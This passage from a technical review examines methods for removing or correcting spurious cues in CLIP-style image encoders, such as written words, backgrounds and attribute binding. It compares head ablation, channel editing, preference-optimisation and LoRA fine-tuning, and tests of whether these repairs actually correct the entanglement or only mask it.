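The result for Qwen3-VL 8B is more encouraging. Accuracy on the easy questions rose from 74.2% to 76.3% with no loss on clean pictures, though the random comparison didn't cover this model. InternVL3.5 8B didn't change. Two training runs of its dictionaries selected quite different heads in the deepest layer, which suggests that its encoder may have no small group of reading heads to remove. The large gains for zero-shot classification don't carry over to systems that pass every patch to a language model.

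### Removing directions within a head

A head can carry more than one kind of information, so removing a whole head may remove something useful. Gentile and colleagues work with smaller parts of a head. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), finds these parts using only the head's weights and no images.

A head's value-output matrix W determines what it passes on from the tokens it attends to. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels. For a token x,

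$$xW=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

Channel k measures how much of direction u_k the token contains, multiplies it by a strength σ_k, and writes the result along direction v_k. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads in total, each with 64 channels, which makes 4,096 channels. Setting one σ_k to zero removes that channel and leaves the head's other 63 unchanged.

SITH names each channel by approximating v_k, projected into the space shared with text, as a sum of a few concepts from a list of more than a million words and phrases. It adds one concept at a time. If r is the part of v_k that the chosen set S doesn't yet explain, the next concept is the one whose embedding g has the highest

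$$r\cdot g+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{g'\in S} g\cdot g'$$

The first term favours concepts that explain what is left of the direction, and the second favours concepts similar to those already chosen. Without the second term, the lists fit the direction better but often mix unrelated words. With it, one channel is described by "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another by "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos". These lists are therefore coherent partly because of the method, so a coherent list doesn't prove that a channel carries only one concept.

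To reduce the effect of backgrounds on Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each channel's list related to backgrounds or locations. They closed every channel rated 3 or higher.

| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random channels closed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads related to backgrounds removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
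| Background channels closed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control does slightly worse than the unchanged model, so the improvement depends on which channels are closed. This is good evidence that the background channels caused many of the mistakes. Closing channels beats removing whole heads by only 2.6 points in the worst group, so most of the benefit comes from finding the right heads. The worst group is still 12 points below the overall figure, compared with nearly 26 before. Since Waterbirds has only two labels, it can't show what else the encoder lost, such as the ability to tell a beach from a forest.

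The same approach did little to steer unsafe queries toward safe content. Gentile and colleagues looked for channels related to violence, nudity and similar themes, switched off the most clearly related ones and reversed the sign of others. They then searched a mixed collection of safe and unsafe items with unsafe queries and counted how often the matching safe item appeared in the top ten results. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, an encoder retrained for this purpose, reached 46.3% for text queries and 62.3% for image queries.

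One likely reason is that the edit changes only the image encoder, so an unsafe text query keeps its original embedding. The image encoder may also spread unsafe themes over many components, including the MLPs and earlier layers, which SITH did not edit. The success on Waterbirds evidently doesn't mean that every concept that can be named is easy to remove, even if the channel names are accurate.

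### Finding heads from labelled mistakes

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) use the encoder's mistakes to find the heads responsible for a spurious cue, without naming any concept. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses only pictures in which the cue points to the wrong class, such as water birds on land. It separates the pictures the encoder classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and records which heads in each group contribute most to the choice between the two classes. Heads that contribute more to the wrong answers presumably carry the background, and those that contribute more to the right answers presumably carry the bird.

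The method then replaces each background head's output with that head's average output over the dataset. Setting the output to zero worked equally well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on how the head is removed. Yeo and colleagues also applied the procedure to links between gender and occupation.

They report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that need no training. However, the full method both removes heads and strengthens the bird heads along directions that describe differences between the classes, which a language model supplies. The paper's example is "water background" against "land background", which would seem to put the spurious cue back in. Because the gain combines the effects of removal and strengthening, it is weaker evidence about removal than the Waterbirds results for SITH.

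Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can also be removed. If feature k has strength f_k and direction d_k, subtracting f_k d_k switches it off. Joseph and colleagues used SAE features in 2025 to steer CLIP away from written words. Liu and colleagues report that this worked about as well as Defense-Prefix, the learned token for text prompts, which averaged 63.6% on RTA-100. SAE features are easier to inspect than heads, but their directions can overlap, so subtracting one also changes the score of any other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

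### The loss of reading

Removing an encoder's reading heads makes it worse at reading. *Dyslexify* measured this by having encoders match pictures of single words to a short list of candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest encoder. The gate in the November method keeps ordinary accuracy high but probably doesn't help much with reading, since it is meant to switch the heads off when a picture contains text.

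Blurring the text in pictures is a simpler defence if the only aim is to classify objects. *Dyslexify* tested this by running a text detector on each picture and blurring whatever it found. This beat head removal for all five encoders, with 79.6% against 68.8% in the largest case, and barely affected ordinary pictures. However, the detector has to run on every picture, whereas removing heads is a single change to the model. Removing heads may therefore be more useful as evidence about how the encoder works than as a defence.

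### Routes that remain

Even after removal with the July method, the encoders still chose the written word instead of the object for 7% to 31% of pictures, depending on the encoder and test set. On the handwritten labels of Materzyńska and colleagues, ViT-L/14 chose the object 68.3% of the time and the word 31.1%, so the word accounted for nearly all its remaining errors.

There are several possible explanations. The method examines only the last fifth of the layers, while *Dyslexify* found text information arriving from about the middle of the network onward. Some late heads may also carry text too weakly for the method to select them. Or other components may take over once the main ones are removed. CLIP seems to have such backups, since Gandelsman and colleagues found that silencing a layer of neurons did much less damage when later layers could respond. One could test for them by measuring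 how much each remaining head pushes the embedding towards the written word before and after the removal. An increase would suggest that the head is a backup, while a steady contribution would suggest that the search missed it.

Because of possible backups, a removal that works is much stronger evidence than one that changes nothing.

### Knowing what to remove

All of these methods require someone to know the unwanted cue. *Dyslexify* and text attribution need pictures with text in a known place. SITH needs a description such as "background or location", and Locate-Then-Correct needs labels for both the class and the cue. Clarity needs the least such knowledge, but low clarity only shows that a head's features lack a common visual theme. Someone still has to check that the theme is text and decide that the encoder can do without it.

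Some entangled concepts share a feature that is real evidence for both, so there is no misleading cue to remove. A garden hose and a snake, for example, share a coiled outline, and removing the components that detect coils would make both harder to recognise. Removing components also can't repair attribute binding, because it doesn't align the image and text encoders or restore lost information about which attribute belongs to which object.

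## What fine-tuning and LoRA repairs achieve on benchmarks

Training can change what a component responds to instead of switching it off. In principle, it could teach an encoder to tell a hose from a snake, or to match a colour to the right object. It can also damage unrelated abilities, so each repair needs separate scores for the failure it targets and for ordinary tasks.

### Written words

Two early repairs put the correction in very different places. PAINT, short for Patching with Interpolation, came out in 2022. It fine-tunes CLIP on a task that CLIP does badly, then mixes the weights from before and after:

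$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

A larger α keeps more of the original model. Defense-Prefix (2023) leaves both encoders unchanged and learns one extra token that goes before the class name in every prompt. Only the text embeddings change, so a photo library could keep its stored image embeddings.

A later repair borrows a technique from language models called preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, used pictures from ImageNet-100 with a misleading word added by a program. The better answer is the caption for the object, and the worse one is the caption for the word. With the text encoder frozen, the loss depends on how far training has moved a picture's embedding towards the better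 answer:

$$h=s\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})\cdot(t_{\text{object}}-t_{\text{word}})$$

They compared three versions. DPO minimises −log σ(βh), so any increase in h lowers the loss, but by less and less as h grows. IPO minimises (h − 1/2β)², so the loss is lowest at a fixed value of h. KTO doesn't require paired answers, because it treats each answer separately as wanted or unwanted. In all three, a penalty keeps the model's answers on clean pictures close to the original ones.

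The first column of results below covers eight datasets, including pets, cars and satellite images, with words added to the images by the same kind of program as in training. The last column gives the average result across three sets of real photographs with misleading words: 171 from Materzyńska and colleagues, 110 from the PAINT project and the 1,000 in RTA-100.

| Repair | Words added by program | RTA-100 | Average of three photograph sets |
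|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.3% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Projection of Materzyńska and colleagues | 35.8% | 57.6% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 46.3% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 40.6% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 65.3% | 67.5% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 62.2% | 66.3% |

The preference methods improve about as much on real photographs as on the programmed words, so they don't just teach the model to ignore one font. But PAINT beats Defense-Prefix by almost six points on programmed words and trails it by more than nine on photographs, so the programmed test is a poor guide to which repair works better in practice. The programmed test also slightly overstates the newer methods' lead. KTO leads the best earlier repair by 5.4 points on average, but by only 3.4 without the satellite images, where its lead is 19.6.

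IPO has the best score on photographs but loses the most accuracy on ordinary pictures. On ImageNetV2, a separate test set for the ImageNet classes, the original model gets 54.2% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 53.8% for DPO, 53.2% for KTO and 47.6% for IPO. DPO and KTO therefore look like better choices. IPO's settings may explain its larger drop. Afzali and colleagues set β to 0.01 for IPO, which makes the target for h equal to 50. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, the object's lead over the word then has to grow by 0.5 in cosine similarity, although a lead of 0.02 is often enough to decide the answer.

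Removing attention heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 by a similar amount with little downside. The comparison is rough because those tests used OpenCLIP encoders.

Afzali and colleagues also trained a version that leaves both encoders frozen and learns one matrix W, which multiplies the image and text embeddings. Any such matrix splits into two rotations and a set of stretch factors, W = UΣVᵀ. After training, they raised the stretch factors to a power k:

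$$W_k=U\,\Sigma^k\,V^\top$$

Setting k = 0 gives the original CLIP's scores, and k = 1 gives the trained model's. Values above 1 favour the object even more, and negative values favour the written word. Unlike a fixed projection, this matrix would let a search tool set k separately for each query.

### Attribute binding

Most binding repairs change the captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues released NegCLIP with ARO in 2022. They trained CLIP further on COCO photographs and added captions with swapped words as wrong answers. Doveh and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Structured Vision & Language Concepts to Vision & Language Models*, used LoRA instead. They used rules or a language model to change a word, such as a colour, in captions from the web. They reported better scores on attributes and relations, but slightly lower zero-shot accuracy.

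It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better binding. NegCLIP, like LABCLIP, was trained on captions that resemble ARO's wrong ones, and Hsieh and colleagues used SugarCrepe to show that the older benchmarks had overstated the gains from such training. Training every weight doesn't guarantee binding on new combinations either. The fully fine-tuned CLIP nearly always failed on the coloured objects that Lewis and colleagues held out of training.

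### Visual detail

Some repairs try to get more detail into the image embedding by connecting it to an image generator. If a generator can redraw a picture accurately from its embedding, the embedding must contain the details. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, started from Stable unCLIP, a generator that draws pictures from CLIP image embeddings:

1. Add random noise ε to a training picture.
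2. Give the generator G the noisy picture and the embedding v of the clean one, and have it predict the noise.
3. Adjust the image encoder, and nothing else, to make the prediction more accurate.

The loss is the squared error

$$\lVert \varepsilon-G(x_{\text{noisy}},\text{step},v)\rVert^2$$

Training took one pass over CC3M's images, without their captions. The loss doesn't involve text, so the image embeddings could drift away from the text embeddings. Freezing the generator is meant to prevent this, because a frozen generator works best with embeddings like the original ones. When the researchers trained the generator too, it predicted the noise slightly better, but the encoder's score on MMVP-VLM, the test of near-identical pairs, fell from 32.6% to 27.4%.

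Two related methods use other generators. DIVA connects CLIP to an ordinary text-to-image generator through a trainable layer, and *GenHancer* trains a small generator from scratch. The table shows results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 after each repair. The last column gives the share of COCO searches that rank the right picture in the top five.

| Encoder | MMVP-VLM | ImageNet | Car models | COCO search |
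|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| DIVA | 25.9% | 75.5% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| GenHancer | 31.9% | 40.2% | 21.0% | 51.0% |
| un2CLIP | 32.6% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

MMVP-VLM has only 135 pairs, and un2CLIP beats GenHancer by one pair, 44 to 43. Guessing would pass about 34, and DIVA passes 35. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because this encoder gives them near-identical embeddings, so nearly any change to the encoder should separate some of them. That alone could raise a score of 19% towards the 25% expected from guessing. It is less likely to explain un2CLIP's score, which is about two standard deviations above guessing. un2CLIP passes none of the 15 orientation pairs, two fewer than the original encoder.

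Segmentation is better evidence, because nobody chose its test pictures for being ones CLIP gets wrong. The task is to label each part of a picture. With the best of four segmentation methods, un2CLIP raised the average score over eight datasets from 30.8 to 34.3, DIVA made no difference, and GenHancer lowered the score to 21.1. Inside LLaVA-1.5, un2CLIP and DIVA both raised the share of MMVP pairs answered correctly from 24.7% to 31.3%.

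GenHancer's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 35 points and un2CLIP's fell by 13. Li and colleagues say they expected this because ignoring fine detail helps an encoder classify images. But that doesn't explain the results on cars and aircraft well. Telling one car model from another takes a lot of detail, yet un2CLIP's accuracy fell by almost 15 points on cars and from 31.7% to 22.0% on aircraft. It seems more likely that the image embeddings now match the class names less well. This doesn't apply to every kind of text, since COCO searches using full captions became more accurate.

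### Backgrounds

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, trained only the projection layers, the final step into the shared space. Their training data was the 4,795 pictures in the Waterbirds training set, which shows 1,057 water birds over water and only 56 over land. They added several terms to CLIP's loss, all of the form

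$$-\log\frac{e^{s\,a\cdot p}}{\sum_{p'}e^{s\,a\cdot p'}+\sum_{q}e^{s\,a\cdot q}}$$

where a and p are embeddings from the same group and the q are embeddings from other groups. In some terms the groups are the two kinds of bird. In others they also depend on the background, so water birds over water form one group and water birds over land another. These terms don't erase the background, and they even push apart pictures of the same kind of bird in different settings.

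In the table, "average" weights each group by its share of the training data, and "worst" is worst-group accuracy.

| Training on Waterbirds | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
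| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' loss, image version | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

Group DRO is an older method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Yang and colleagues emphasise their method's gains of 23 and 32 points over training with the classification loss. But continuing to train with CLIP's own loss on the same pictures comes within a point of the new method for both encoders, so the extra terms add very little accuracy. Every method, including this simple baseline, also benefited from background labels, because the researchers kept the model from the point in training where worst-group accuracy on a validation set was highest, and measuring that requires labelled backgrounds.

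The extra terms have a clearer effect on which part of the picture the encoder uses. Yang and colleagues measured how well a heat map of each prediction overlapped with the bird, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ResNet-50's worst group, the overlap was 0.13 after training with CLIP's own loss and 0.59 with the extra terms. For the ViT, the overlap hardly changed, from 0.70 to 0.71. Heat maps only approximate what a model uses, but the ResNet result suggests that two models can reach nearly the same worst-group accuracy using different parts of the picture.

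*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) looks for misleading cues without being told what they are. It cuts pictures into regions, groups regions with similar embeddings, and looks for groups whose presence is associated with wrong answers. It then fine-tunes the model with a loss that moves these suspect regions away from the class they are associated with and moves the other regions towards the right class name. To test the method, Varma and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-style models on COCO training pictures chosen so that some object nearly always appeared with a certain label, and kept the cases where the model learned the link.

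In the 106 COCO cases where the search for the cue had worked well, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning on a rebalanced sample and 40.8% with the new method. The new method's lead over rebalancing is 3.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 8.2%. The lead shrinks to 1.3 points when a looser standard for the search admits 192 cases. An adapted version of Yang and colleagues' loss reached 30.7%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

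These scores are far below the 90% on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has only two labels and one known cue, and researchers can stop training when accuracy on the worst-performing group is highest. Users whose data has many classes and an unknown cue can probably expect results closer to those on COCO.

Varma and colleagues also ran their search on models they hadn't fine-tuned. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 points more often when the picture showed a shop sign with writing. Writing can evidently be a background cue too, so a repair that makes the encoder ignore it could make the encoder worse at recognising restaurants.

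### How closely the tests resemble the training data

A test is easier for a repaired encoder when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, or when the same program altered both. The table compares the main results on this point. Gains are in percentage points over the original encoder, except RaVL's, which are over ordinary fine-tuning.

| Repair and test | Gain | What the test shares with training |
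|---|---|---|
| IPO, words added by program | 19.8 | The way of adding words, but not the photographs |
| IPO, real photographs with words | 20.7 | Neither the photographs nor the way of adding words |
| un2CLIP, MMVP-VLM | 13.3 | No training set, but the pairs were chosen to fool this encoder |
| Yang and colleagues' loss, worst group of Waterbirds | 56.5 | The dataset, both labels and both kinds of background |
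| RaVL, worst group in COCO | 9.8 | The dataset and the cue, but not the link between cue and label |

Waterbirds shows by far the largest gain, and it is the test that shares the most with its training data. It also started from the lowest accuracy relative to guessing, so it had more room to improve. Only the written-word repairs have results on both a closely matched test and a clearly different one. On the different test, the preference methods keep their whole gain, while PAINT loses almost half of its gain.

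### Where LoRA acts in the encoder

Most of these repairs train either a whole encoder or a thin layer at the end. LoRA lies between the two, and its user has to choose a rank and which matrices to adapt. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* gives a typical setting for an image encoder. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) uses rank 16 on the query and key matrices of a ViT-B/16. These matrices are 768 by 768, and there are two in each of 12 layers, so LoRA trains

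$$12\times 2\times 16\times(768+768)=589{,}824$$

numbers, or about 0.7% of the model.

The choice of matrices limits what kind of repair is possible. Token i attends to token j with a weight proportional to

$$e^{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)/\sqrt{d}}$$

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and d is the size of the vectors they produce. These matrices decide where a head looks, while the value and output matrices decide what it passes on. An update to queries and keys could therefore teach a reading head to look away from a sticky note. It can't directly change what the head writes into the class token when it does look at one. The rank-one repair that deletes a shared direction, W − (Wu)uᵀ, would have to go into the value or output matrix, or into an MLP.

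LoRA is usually slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning. On six image datasets in the same paper, full fine-tuning averaged 89.4% and LoRA 87.4%. LoRA scored lower on five of the datasets and higher on one, which contained scenes. The encoder was a plain ViT trained without captions, not CLIP. For CLIP, Gentile and colleagues found that both methods left the heads' main output directions almost unchanged.

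The paper's own method, FVAE-LoRA, tries to keep misleading cues out of the update. It replaces LoRA's matrix A with a small network that splits a layer's input into two codes, z₁ and z₂. Both codes help to reconstruct the input during training, but only z₁ affects the model's answer:

$$\text{output}=Wx+Bz_1$$

An extra loss term pushes the two codes apart, which is meant to make z₁ represent the bird and z₂ the background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three datasets with misleading cues, and how much it varies between runs.

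| Dataset and misleading cue | LoRA, overall | LoRA, worst group | FVAE-LoRA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 90.4% | 75.5 ± 0.9% | 75.9 ± 3.7% |
| Four kinds of animal, background | 88.2% | 54.8 ± 8.1% | 62.0 ± 4.8% |
| CelebA hair colour, gender | 96.1% | 40.0 ± 3.5% | 43.3 ± 6.7% |

The ranges overlap on all three datasets, so there is little evidence that the split works as intended. The plain LoRA results are more informative. Plain LoRA classifies 96% of CelebA faces correctly overall but only 40% in the worst group, so keeping the update small doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut. The comparison leaves out full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA is any worse. CLIP may also behave differently. Yang and colleagues dropped CelebA from their study because CLIP didn't have the usual trouble with the dataset's smallest group.

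### How LoRA picks up planted cues

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis at Brown University, Mateos Salles (2026) studied this more directly by planting cues in the training data. In the language experiments, some film reviews in one class contained a stray date or country name. In the image experiments, the pictures in each class carried a patch specific to that class. Salles measured the gap in accuracy between test examples with the cue and those without it. A large gap means the model relies on the cue.

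The table gives the gap in percentage points for LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. The language model is Snowflake's arctic-embed-l, with cues in half of the examples. The image rows use only the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Model and cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one country name | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
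| Language model, one date | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Language model, country names, 10% of text length | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Language model, dates, 10% of text length | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| CLIP image encoder, patch on 75% of pictures | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CLIP image encoder, patch on every picture | 77.2 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 87.8 |

Mateos Salles concludes that the effect of rank is not monotonic. More exactly, its direction depends on the cue. A higher rank makes the language model rely on the cue more when it is a single country name and less when it is many country names. Single dates are an exception in this model, since their gap shrinks slightly as the rank goes up.

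The thesis explains this with a simple model in which a cue shifts every embedding along the same direction ψ:

$$\phi(x_{\text{cue}})=\phi(x)+\alpha\psi$$

A rank-one update can detect one direction, but learning the real task takes many directions. When the cue is strong and common, extra rank goes into learning the task, and the model relies on the cue less. This half of the explanation is convincing, but it is harder to see why extra rank should increase reliance on a weak cue that rank one could already detect. Mateos Salles presents the explanation as a consistent set of assumptions, not a proof.

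CLIP's image encoder behaved differently from the language models. The gap stayed at about four points or less as long as at least a quarter of the pictures in each class had no patch. When every picture had one, the encoder nearly always classified pictures with patches correctly but did little better than guessing on pictures without them. When only one of the ten classes carried the patch, on all of its pictures, the gap was ten points, as expected if the model never recognised that class without its patch. A linear probe on the frozen encoder, which can't reshape the features around the cue as LoRA can, was less affected, with a gap of 16.7 points when all ten classes had patches.

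This suggests including enough counterexamples in the repair's training data, such as misleading labels that aren't on white paper. A modest share might be enough to prevent a new shortcut, although a coloured patch on a CIFAR-10 picture is a much simpler cue than most real ones.

When Mateos Salles trained all of CLIP with its contrastive loss and captions such as "An image of a cat", the gap mostly stayed below a tenth of a point, even when the patch was on every picture of a class. In the thesis, Mateos Salles attributes the small gap to the loss. The caption doesn't mention the patch, so its embedding acts as a fixed anchor, and the loss penalizes moving the picture's embedding away from it.

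That can't be the whole explanation, because if the patch always appears with one caption, using it to move the picture closer to that caption also lowers the contrastive loss. A simpler possibility is that CLIP already matches most CIFAR-10 pictures with the right class name, so a shortcut would correct few errors, whereas a new classifier on top of the image encoder has to learn its labels from scratch. Contrastive training doesn't always prevent shortcuts, since CLIP-style models learned planted links in the COCO experiments by Varma and colleagues.

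The thesis also starts from models that don't yet use the planted cue, whereas a repair starts from an encoder that already relies on a written word or a background. LoRA has to undo that reliance without replacing it with a new shortcut. Resisting a new patch on CIFAR-10 is therefore only indirect evidence that LoRA can repair such an encoder.

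## Whether fine-tuning corrects the entanglement or masks it

A repair can score well on pictures like its training data whether it corrects an entanglement or only masks it. A small example shows how alike the two can look. Let a, b and c be perpendicular input vectors of length one, where a stands for a pictured taxi, b for the written word "taxi" and c for white paper. The encoder is a matrix W with

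$$Wa=(1,0),\qquad Wb=(0.8,0.6),\qquad Wc=(0,0)$$

The taxi and the word have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the encoder ignores paper. Now compare two updates, both of rank one:

$$W_{\text{word}}=W-\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}b^\top,\qquad W_{\text{paper}}=W-\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}c^\top$$

The word update detects the word and subtracts (0.8, 0), which moves the word to (0, 0.6), perpendicular to the taxi. The paper update subtracts the same vector whenever it detects white paper. If every training picture shows the word on white paper, the input is b + c and both updates give (0, 0.6), so they have the same training error and the same score on test pictures from the same source. If someone paints the word on a van door instead, the paper update does nothing, and the cosine between the word and the taxi is 0.8 again. The paper update also shrinks a real taxi with a paper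 notice in its window from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), and the rest of the picture can then outweigh the taxi.

Plain gradient descent would land between the two, so correction is a matter of degree. Each training step changes W by some output vector times the input (b + c)ᵀ, so the update affects the word and the paper equally. It subtracts (0.4, 0) for each, which leaves the word without paper at (0.4, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.55. Adding pictures of blank white paper to the training set, and requiring them to keep their old embeddings, would push the update towards the word alone.

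### Captions that change the words but not the meaning

The most direct way to tell whether fine-tuning has corrected the entanglement or masked it is to test the encoder on inputs that the fine-tuning didn't cover. Most fine-tuning methods meant to repair binding train on captions with a word changed or swapped, and every altered caption is wrong. An encoder can therefore reduce its error by learning to spot altered captions, regardless of the image.

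Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with hard positives, which are altered captions that are still true. For a picture of brown grass, "chestnut grass" is acceptable but "blue grass" is wrong. They made 27,443 hard positives using 38 hand-written substitutions, and another 28,748 by reordering captions. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", while the wrong caption describes an open cat and a crouched door.

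The table shows how often each encoder scored a true caption above the wrong one. The figures for altered true captions follow from the published accuracies and the share of items where an encoder ranked only one of the two true captions above the wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. All the encoders are versions of CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Encoder | Replacement, original caption | Replacement, altered true caption | Swap, original caption | Swap, altered true caption |
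|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 55.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 57.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| SVLC, the LoRA repair by Doveh and colleagues | 76.6% | 52.3% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| DAC-LLM, which adds captions written by a language model | 87.6% | 50.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Trained on wrong and altered true captions | 69.0% | 63.9% | 73.2% | 71.9% |

On replacements, the LoRA repair gained 15 points with the original captions and lost about 3 with altered captions that were still true. DAC-LLM looked like the best repair on the old test, but it did no better than guessing on the altered captions. Its average cosine similarity was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for wrong ones and 0.131 for altered true ones. DAC-LLM had masked the entanglement by learning to give altered captions lower scores, even when they were true.

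For swaps, by contrast, the repairs gained nearly as much with reordered true captions as with the originals, so they don't simply penalise a change in word order. But an encoder could reject "the open cat" from the text alone, the same weakness that SugarCrepe found in older tests. So the gain on swaps is compatible with better binding but doesn't establish it.

Adding captions that were altered but still true to the training data raised the replacement score from 55.2% to 63.9%. The benefit depended partly on whether training and testing used the same kind of change. The encoder ranked both true captions above the wrong one on 59.0% of replacement items when the training used only replacements, compared with 51.6% when it used only swaps. On swap items, the score was 61.9% after training with only swaps and 55.6% after training with only replacements.

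Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, added a second true caption to 4,757 items from SugarCrepe, so a model had to rank both true captions above the wrong one. The LoRA-repaired model scored lower than the original CLIP on four of the five kinds of change. For example, its score fell from 65.6% to 57.0% on replaced attributes and from 56.3% to 47.3% on replaced relations. It improved only on swapped attributes, from 45.2% to 48.4%.

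The fine-tuned model's text encoder had often improved, though. When Dumpala and colleagues compared captions only with each other, its score on replaced relations rose from 38.6% to 51.3%. Fine-tuning made some captions easier to tell apart without making them match the right pictures.

NegCLIP did better, gaining on four of the five kinds of change, including a rise from 45.2% to 58.0% on swapped attributes. This is some evidence of a partial correction, since the wrong captions are plausible and the second true caption has new wording. But NegCLIP was trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's pictures, which could explain part of the gain. These results also all come from small encoders and repairs from 2022 and 2023.

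### Pictures that separate a cue from its label

A matching test for images shows a cue without the object it usually accompanies. To find cues worth testing, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, looked at how a classifier's weights relate to words. Their method, BEE, works as follows:

1. Start a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen embeddings with the text embedding of each class name as that class's weights.
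2. Train the classifier. Its weights drift away from the class names, towards whatever helps to sort the training pictures.
3. Collect words and phrases from automatic captions of those pictures, and remove any that name a class.
4. Rank the remaining concepts for each class k by the score below, where t_c is the concept's text embedding and w_k is the trained weight vector.

$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot t_c-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot t_c$$

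For ImageNet's "fire truck" class, one of the top concepts was "firemen". A test used 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, all checked by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen, but in only 5.3% of those with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although no truck was visible. ImageNet's validation pictures would hardly reveal this, because they rarely show firemen without a truck.

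The score uses only the final weights, so it can't measure how much of the link came from training. The embeddings of "fire truck" and "firemen" are probably close from the start. Păduraru and colleagues leave separating the two sources as an open problem, but point out that ImageNet classifiers unrelated to CLIP make the same mistake. ResNet-50's accuracy on the peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1%. One could check a repair by calculating the score with both the starting and final weights and seeing whether the unwanted cue had lost influence.

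They also trained on Waterbirds after removing every bird on the wrong background, so that habitat always matched the label, as in the white-paper example. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings reached 43.2% accuracy in the worst group. Group DRO reached only 38.9%, because the training data no longer contained the mismatched groups it needed.

Naming the cue worked better. For each concept that BEE found, the researchers added the penalty

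$$\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k\cdot t_c-\frac1N\sum_j w_j\cdot t_c\right)^2$$

where N is the number of classes and s is CLIP's scale. It discourages the classifier from matching "forest" more closely to one kind of bird than to the other. Worst-group accuracy rose to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random unrelated concepts. This is still only slightly better than guessing. Repairs whose training data included a few dozen water birds over land came close to 90%, though they also trained part of the encoder.

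### Comparing the weights before and after

Inspecting the weights might show what a repair changed without the need to guess which new inputs to try. Gentile and colleagues found that the attention heads' output directions barely changed when they fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, with or without LoRA. To measure this, they paired each output direction v_n of a head's original value-output matrix with its closest match v′_n afterwards and calculated

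$$\text{similarity}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n (v_n\cdot v'_n)^2\,(\sigma_n\sigma'_n)^2}{\sum_n (\sigma_n\sigma'_n)^2}}$$

where σ is the strength of each channel. A value of 1 means that the directions didn't change.

This measure can't distinguish correction from masking. In the taxi example, the similarity is 0.95 for the update that separates the word from the taxi everywhere and 0.996 for the update that only detects paper, so both would count as stable. The measure also gives little weight to a change in one channel. If a head had 64 equally strong channels and training completely replaced one of them, the similarity would still be √(63/64), or about 0.992.

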